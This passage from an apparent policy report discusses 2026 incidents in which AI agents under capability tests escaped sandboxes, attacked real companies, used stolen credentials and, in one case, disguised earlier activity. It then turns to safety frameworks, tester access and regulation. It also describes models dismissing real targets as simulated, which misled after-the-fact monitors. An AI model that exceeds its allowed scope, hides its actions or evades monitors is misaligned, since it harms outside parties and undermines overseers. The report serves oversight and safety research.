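| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | Misconfiguration | Published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Misconfiguration | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four runs |
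| Anthropic, internal research model | Misconfiguration | Broke into a company's application, then stopped when it realised the target was real |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Misconfiguration | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| Irregular, a Meta model | Misconfiguration | Exploited a flaw in an outside service |
| OpenAI, several models | Escape | Broke out of isolation and entered Hugging Face's systems |

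These routes call for different precautions. AISI knew its agents were online and had judged the risk acceptable with earlier, weaker models. It admits it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Anthropic mistakenly thought its tests were offline, and its prompts told the models so. Irregular was the partner in all of Anthropic's incidents and in Meta's, so a mistake at one supplier can affect several developers. A developer can prevent this kind of accident by checking every connection before a test begins.

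An escape is harder to prevent than the other incidents, because the models get past a barrier that the tester believed was sound. It also reveals a dangerous capability that the others don't. In March 2026, AISI had introduced SandboxEscapeBench, a set of tasks that measures whether agents can break out of their test environments.

McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, calls OpenAI's case more of a containment story than an attacker story. That description fits the misconfigured tests better, because OpenAI's environment was isolated and the models got out through a flaw nobody knew about. Good security would still have limited the damage, since OpenAI's monitor could have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in if it had been running.

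These incidents can't show which models misbehave more often, because the runs differed in internet access. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, while AISI's involved one run in 12. But Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access, whereas AISI's agents all had it. Anthropic's incidents do show how long an accident can go unnoticed. The earliest of the three dated from April, and by late July Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, neither of which had detected anything.

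### Why realistic tests are hard to contain

To find out the most a model can do, testers test it under the conditions a capable attacker would have. Nearly all of these conditions also make an accident more likely or more serious.

| Choice | Benefit for measurement | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | The agent can get the tools an attacker would use | It can reach real people and systems |
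| Safeguards switched off | The score reflects what someone could do after getting past them | Nothing blocks a harmful action |
| Realistic targets | Results are more likely to apply to real networks | The agent may confuse real and fictional targets |
| Very difficult tasks | Strong models still have room to fail | The agent may look for a solution outside the test |

Anthropic found that the classifiers it uses on Claude Fable 5, a public model, would have blocked its three main incidents. But turning on the classifiers during a capability test would have hidden the capability Anthropic wanted to measure, so testers need to build protection into the test environment instead of the model.

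AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had changed its internet access, monitoring and test design, with help from the NCSC. It described these changes as a first phase, after which it could resume most but not all of its evaluation activity. AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra without cyber safeguards on Zero Energy, its hardest network.

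Staff now have to justify internet access for each test, and AISI can control which connections an agent makes. These restrictions make the tests somewhat less realistic. If an agent can't download a tool that an attacker could, it may fail a task that the attacker would complete, and the score will understate the danger. AISI can supply tools in advance, but it has to guess which ones the agent will try to use.

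Live monitoring interferes less with the test, because an agent that stays within the rules can work as before. The monitor can flag or block an action outside the test's scope as it happens. But a blocked run has no natural result. Testers have to count it as a failure, leave it out or let the agent resume, and METR's trouble with cheating shows how much such a choice can change a score.

The monitor also has to judge actions correctly. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 attack because they accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour.

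AISI also checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way, and designs tests assuming that a capable model may go beyond its instructions. These checks take little effort and make the scores easier to interpret, since failing an impossible task is not evidence of inability.

Clearer instructions are another easy precaution. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online if the prompts had stated which systems were in scope. However, *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It recommends limited permissions, credentials that expire quickly and rehearsed emergency shutdowns. That seems right for tests of a model's limits, because testers are still learning how the model behaves and can't assume it will obey.

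The safest alternative is to simulate everything. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) used Petri, a tool in which language models invent the response to each of the agent's actions. No command reaches a real computer, so AISI could safely switch off Astra's classifiers. Astra attacked targets outside its task more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. But a simulated internet may contain mistakes that the real one wouldn't, and a model that notices them may behave differently.

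### Misaligned models, bad instructions or mistaken beliefs

The incidents are unusual evidence about propensity because the models acted on real systems rather than in a simulation. Investigators have tried to find out why the models behaved as they did, and there are three main explanations: the models were misaligned, the testers gave them bad instructions, or the models thought the setting was fictional.

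In July, Anthropic favoured the last two. It called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet access, and they often wrote that the systems they found were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had decided that it had inferred too much about the models' beliefs from what they wrote.

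Much of the new evidence came from resampling. Anthropic restarted the model from a chosen point in the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack and edited what it saw. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it mistakenly believed the internet wasn't real, better evidence that it was real should have stopped the attack. With better evidence, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous.

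In another experiment, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model individual results from the incident, without the preceding history. These copies were much more likely than the original to recognise that the system was real. The results therefore contained evidence that the system was real, which the original discounted while pursuing the task. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", and calls the willingness to continue despite possible harm "recklessness".

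Different explanations fit the other models. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking it was allowed. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, which suggests unclear instructions were an important cause. The internal research model stopped once it realised its target was real, which looked reassuring in July, but it continued the attack most of the time when Anthropic resampled the run.

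AISI initially had similar doubts, and in its incident report it described the evidence about what the agent believed as mixed. On 23 October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported on simulated versions of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently.

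Mythos 5 was right that the people weren't real, since these were simulations, but it reached that conclusion for bad reasons. The same reasons could lead it to the wrong conclusion on the real internet, as they already had. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's output describes its situation as a simulation.

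Bad instructions only partly explain AISI's incident. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the intended scope to solve the task. The agents also had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. But some agents attacked even though they had what they needed to solve the task properly. And a human security tester given a vague brief would be expected to know that it didn't include deceiving a stranger.

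In later tests, Anthropic gave several models the same simulated task, which had no solution within the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The flawed task alone can't explain this difference, since all three models faced it.

The newer models' lower rate may not mean they are safer, because they took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models improved through better training or because they noticed the test. Anthropic has some evidence that better training helped, since adding more alignment exercises reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, but it didn't find a single root cause of the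 problem.

Misalignment therefore seems to be a large part of the explanation, in the limited sense that models pursued an assigned task by means their developers didn't intend. Neither AISI nor Anthropic reported a model pursuing a goal of its own. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models worked alone and didn't hide what they had done. AISI's incident is more worrying because one agent disguised its earlier activity and others used accounts left for them.

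GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, and AISI has no product to sell. These facts make a publicity stunt less likely, although some commentators suspected one meant to show off powerful new products, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A better reason for caution is that AISI and Anthropic were investigating their own tests and models. Anthropic has given METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation.

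Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack and Claude's usual safeguards are on. But Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed that any of its models would behave this badly. The company had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of fiction and had no permitted solution, and it has now added one to those tests.

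## Who tests, with what access, and under what rules

Test results have led developers to hold models back, restrict who can use them and add protections. In nearly every case, though, the developer decided what the results meant. Outsiders can check only what the developer shows them, and often have less than a week to do it. As of December 2026, no US federal law requires a company to let outsiders test a model before release, and the UK's AISI gets early access only because developers agree to it.

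### How three companies tie results to action

OpenAI has the most direct rule. Its *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model that reaches a "high" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches a "critical" threshold, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. An internal group of OpenAI's leaders recommends which safeguards to use.

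Google DeepMind starts preparing when a model crosses an alert threshold. When a model reaches a critical level, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model, according to its 2025 framework announcement. The release decision then depends on whether the reviewers accept an argument that the remaining risk is manageable.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The original listed capability levels and the protections each required. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates its recommendations for the industry from the company's own safety roadmap and its Risk Reports, which are published assessments of the danger from its models. It also has an appendix on commitments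 related to competitors.

| Company | What a worrying result leads to | What remains a matter of judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No deployment without safeguards, and at the critical level, safeguards during development too | Whether the safeguards reduce the risk "sufficiently" |
| Google DeepMind | Early preparation, then a review of a safety case before release | Whether the remaining risk is manageable |
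| Anthropic | An assessment in a Risk Report, with outside review in some cases | Which protections the result calls for |

People disagree about whether Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy was an improvement. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on for important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments on paper that it won't follow. Both points seem right. A promise that a company would drop under pressure is worth little, but outsiders can at least notice when the company drops it.

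Outside review could make up for some of this loss. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report, and the reviewers have needed its approval, according to Anthropic's list of policy changes. This lets people outside the company's management start a review.

Other companies' frameworks share this weakness. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, with an older version of its policy. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the AI industry's youth does not fully explain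 the low scores.

Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and didn't make clear who had the final decision. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. These scores measure written policies, and a company may act more or less carefully than its documents suggest. But when a commitment is this vague, outsiders can't predict what the company will decide or tell whether it has kept the commitment.

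### When results changed a release

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest case of a company holding back a model. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) recounts that Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public, arguing that it was too great a threat to cybersecurity. In AISI's tests that month, Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a simulated network called The Last Ones, which supported the concern. But Anthropic had dropped cyberattacks from its formal thresholds two months earlier, so it seems to have made its most cautious release decision without a threshold that required it.

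By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September with safeguards, even though the model met the critical threshold for hacking. Its framework allows release at any capability level if protection is sufficient. OpenAI said it was applying the same principle as in June 2025, when its models were approaching the high threshold in biology and it strengthened safeguards, expanded tests, brought in outside experts and added security controls.

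In these two cases, a threshold was neither necessary nor sufficient for holding a model back. OpenAI's safeguards may have justified its different decision, but few outsiders can run the safeguard tests needed to judge that.

Outside testers have also prompted smaller changes. When SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra would help with dangerous DNA orders once its filters were off, OpenAI supplied a version that refused. Outside tests probably help most often in this way, by finding a specific fault that the developer can fix without delaying the release much.

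Warnings from inside a company can have less effect. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the models broke into Hugging Face. According to emails the newspaper saw, executives had called for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

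Companies have also changed a threshold once their models neared or passed it, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it narrowed its threshold for models that help well-resourced teams develop new biological weapons. Anthropic had a good reason, since almost any useful tool helps skilled people a little. But a company that wanted to avoid the consequences of a test result could make the same change and give the same reason.

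Stelling and colleagues point out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell a sensible correction from a weaker commitment. Anthropic keeps a public log. As a further protection, a developer could judge an already trained model under both the old and new definitions and publish both verdicts.

Governments have also restricted access to models. By July 2026, the US administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That same month, Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

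### Three levels of access

How much an outside tester can conclude depends on what the developer provides. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) considers access to the model, information about it, and time. It combines the first two into three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
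|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the tester sends requests and reads the output, sometimes including the model's reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the tester also sees some internal data | Substantial | A model with a significant jump in abilities |
| AL3 | White-box: the tester can examine all internal activity and train the model further | Comprehensive | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the results |

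AL1 can support a claim that someone can get past a model's safeguards, or that the model has an ability, particularly if the developer supplies a version without refusals or filters. It provides poor support for a claim that a model *lacks* an ability, because the tester has few ways to find out why the model failed.

AL2 allows better estimates of how likely a model is to do something. Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who can only send requests needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it. With grey-box access, the tester can see the probability the model gave to each token. If the answer has three tokens and the model gives each of them a probability of 10% at its point in the answer, then

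chance of the whole answer = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

and the tester learns this without waiting for the answer to appear. This works for short answers that the tester can write down in advance, but not for a network attack with hundreds of possible routes.

The information that comes with AL2 may be as useful as the technical access. Testers who know how the developer ran its own tests can look for gaps in those tests and check whether the reported scores came from the version the public will get.

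A developer may justify releasing a model by claiming that it cannot do something. AL3 access provides the best support for such a claim, because testers can train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. An outsider with AL1 access can confirm little more than that the model failed the outsider's own tests.

The levels can mislead when a tester has much more of one of the three kinds of access than another. A tester may have full access to a model for only three days, or plenty of documents but no permission to train the model. A developer that reported "AL3 access" would still need to state how long the tester had.

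Giving a tester access also doesn't let the public check the result. For example, readers of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research can't see most of the key evidence, so they have to trust METR as well as Anthropic. That is still better than having to trust only Anthropic, provided METR can say publicly when it disagrees.

### How long testers get

Charnock and colleagues found that outside testers usually get days, not weeks. The longest category in their scheme is more than 20 business days.

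| Tester and model | Time |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research, GPT-6 Astra | 3 days |
| SecureBio, GPT-6.2 Astra | 4 days until its preliminary findings |
| Apollo Research and AISI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Less than a week |
| METR's estimate of a time horizon, any model | At least 1 to 2 weeks needed |
| US government, under the June 2026 order | Up to 30 days |

Short testing windows are becoming harder to work with as models take on longer tasks. On AISI's Zero Energy network, GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours to succeed. Testers can start many runs at once, but if they discovered a fault in the set-up after those runs finished, a three-day window would not leave enough time to fix it and run the set again. They would have to publish a doubtful result or publish nothing.

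A rushed tester may also overestimate a model, for example by counting a run in which the model cheated. Charnock and colleagues note that longer tests let evaluators repeat and debug their work, which reduces both overestimates and underestimates. Longer tests also take up the developer's staff time and may delay the release.

### The security objections

Developers have good reasons to be careful about the access they give testers. A version of a model without refusals could help a dishonest tester carry out a cyberattack. Testers who learn how a filter works also learn how to get past it, and an attacker could steal that knowledge from them. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, such as its size. An evaluator who works for several companies might accidentally disclose one company's methods to another.

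Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe these risks in more detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. Google supported the project, which drew on workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists. Their categories include theft of the model, tampering with it, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues after the test should have ended. They match each risk with the kinds of access that create it, so that a developer can choose precautions for each test.

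| Objection | Proposed answer |
|---|---|
| A tester could copy the model | Let testers run their analyses through an interface, with the parameters on the developer's servers |
| A tester could misuse a version without safeguards | Record what each tester does, and limit access to what the test needs |
| Someone could steal a tester's login details | Use temporary accounts that switch themselves off |
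| Confidential documents could leak | Use encrypted transfers, legal agreements or a reading room on the company's premises |
| Supervising testers takes up staff time | Follow a common standard, and appoint one person to coordinate the work |

Charnock and colleagues think these precautions, most of which are routine in other industries, can probably reduce the risks enough. More ambitious tools would let testers examine a model without exposing its secrets, but they are still too slow or awkward for large-scale use.

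The incidents of summer 2026 make the objections somewhat stronger, because models escaped or reached the internet from testers' own environments. Testers shouldn't have a model without safeguards if they can't contain it. But developers had the same kind of accident, so the incidents support stricter rules for everyone who runs such tests, rather than leaving all the tests to developers.

### The rules in December 2026

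The US, California, the EU and the UK have quite different arrangements.

| Rules | What they ask for | Tests by outsiders before release | What backs them |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026 | Early government access to models with strong hacking abilities | Voluntary, up to 30 days | Nothing in the order compels a developer to take part |
| US Joint Commitment of September 2026 | Internal controls, an external auditor and a review by a board committee | Not specified | The companies' word |
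| California's SB 53 | A published safety framework | Not required | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU Code of Practice | A safety framework and "appropriate" access for outside evaluators | Expected, but the level of access is open | The EU's AI Act |
| UK agreements with AISI | Early access for AISI | Voluntary | Nothing |

According to Mondaq, the US administration had resisted AI rules but decided to act because of models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber. A draft order from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that some people in industry pushed for 14 days. On 2 June, President Trump signed a version with 30 days.

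The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to create a classified test of hacking ability. The head of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose these partners together. The order states that it does not authorise any licensing requirement.

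*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the testing framework by its deadline at the start of August. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the framework had still not been published on 10 September. The reasons for keeping test questions secret don't apply to the general rules, such as what happens after a bad result.

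The Congressional Research Service says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declines to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short. The scheme also covers only one danger, hacking. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA's double role, because the same official sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory do the assessments and agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and don't depend on AI companies for money.

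At the end of September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a Joint Commitment with the White House. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. In December, the companies agreed on deadlines. They are to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The companies will choose and presumably pay the auditors, which gives the auditors some reason not to upset them.

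The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They are a response to the summer's break-ins and have little to do with whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

California relies on disclosure through SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage severe risks, including risks from models they use only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate document to show how its practices fit this law and the EU Code.

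The fine by itself is a weak deterrent. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, releasing it a day early would earn about $27 million, far more than the maximum fine for one violation. Bad publicity and lawsuits may matter more, and a public framework gives critics and courts something to compare with the company's behaviour. But the law also gives companies a reason to promise little, because fewer commitments mean fewer possible violations.

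*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends California's law as a way to gather evidence. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions, then checks their claims. According to the report, California still needs better ways to evaluate models and more complete incident reports. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

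The EU goes further on paper. Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks have legal obligations under the AI Act, and can show compliance by signing the EU's Code of Practice. The Code asks developers to give outside evaluators appropriate model access, information and time. "Appropriate" may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues designed their three levels to match these phrases, but their interpretation is not official. Until regulators settle the meaning, a developer could argue that a few days of black-box access is appropriate.

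### A dispute over who tests first

AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues, without a legal right to see any of them. In September 2026, its access turned out to depend on the US government as well as on the companies. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, reports that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

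The White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Waiting makes some sense for hacking, because anyone with early access to a model could use it to find flaws in American software. But it delays a second check by British testers. If each government's testers independently had a 60% chance of noticing a given danger, at least one of them would notice it 84% of the time. The order's tests cover only hacking, while AISI also looks at biology, chemistry and alignment.

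The US soon changed its position. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American companies could again give AISI early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI has since tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Earlier, on 9 October, the new US task force on AI said that developers must report security incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

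The episode lasted less than three weeks, but it is a strong argument against relying on informal access. eWeek reported that the UK government was considering a legal requirement, which could oblige a developer to submit a model before selling it there. The US could still ask the developer not to submit it, and the developer might then delay its British release.

### Voluntary, mandatory or licensed tests

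Under a voluntary system, developers choose whether to take part. Under a mandatory one, they have to allow the tests but can still decide what to do about the results. Under a licensing system, they can't release a model until a regulator approves it.

Supporters of voluntary tests argue that the methods change too fast for law. A statute written in 2024 might have required tests to use a token limit that by 2026 was too low to show most of what a model could do. Companies also cooperate more readily when they don't expect a penalty, and good tests need their help, from supplying a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests to explaining a strange result. Trump's simpler reason was that models are complex and hard for outsiders to "get into."

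A voluntary system works worst for the developers that most need it, because a careless company, or one with an alarming result, has the strongest reason to stay out. Participation is also not always a free choice. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the June order as voluntary with "mandatory implications", and a government that can make Anthropic suspend access to a model has ways to discourage companies from refusing to take part. Companies then face pressure without the published rules and rights of appeal that usually come with a legal duty.

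A law could require developers to accept tests and could set the minimum access and time that testers get. The tests would affect a release only if the company, a court or the public reacted to the results. Some critics would rely more on liability. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who wants both legal liability and regulation, along with an end to the race between developers. Liability gives a company a reason to look for dangers that no regulator thought to test for. It works less well for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage.

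Licensing is the only one of the three in which a bad result automatically stops a release, and it relies most heavily on the tests. A regulator that approves a model because it failed a set of hacking tasks is officially endorsing an inability claim, with all the weaknesses of such claims. If the tests are too strict or too slow, defenders lose access to tools that could help them fix software. Licensing also gives officials a lot of power, which is hard to check if the criteria are classified. It therefore seems easiest to justify when it applies only to the few models that have already raised concerns under the developer's own safety checks, and when the process has a fixed time limit and the reasons for any refusal are published.

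Three major bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of any advanced model. None of the three had become law by 4 December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

Some of the support for binding rules comes from AI companies themselves. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and government power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies want rules they can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. These companies also employ many of the people who understand the tests, so they could steer a regulator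 towards standards their own models already meet.

One reply is that the rules can be limited to the most capable models. SB 53 requires only large developers to publish a framework, and a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model would have nothing to submit. This addresses the worry about small companies better than the worry about influence. A company just behind the leaders would still bear the full cost of compliance, with less revenue to cover it.

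Another reply is that the voluntary system already gives companies more influence than capture would. They write their own thresholds, decide how long testers get, and choose their auditors. A law would reduce that influence, even if the companies had helped to draft it, if it gave the regulator its own staff, used testers whom developers don't pay, and made the criteria public. Checking a bill for those features is a better test of capture than checking whether Anthropic supports it.
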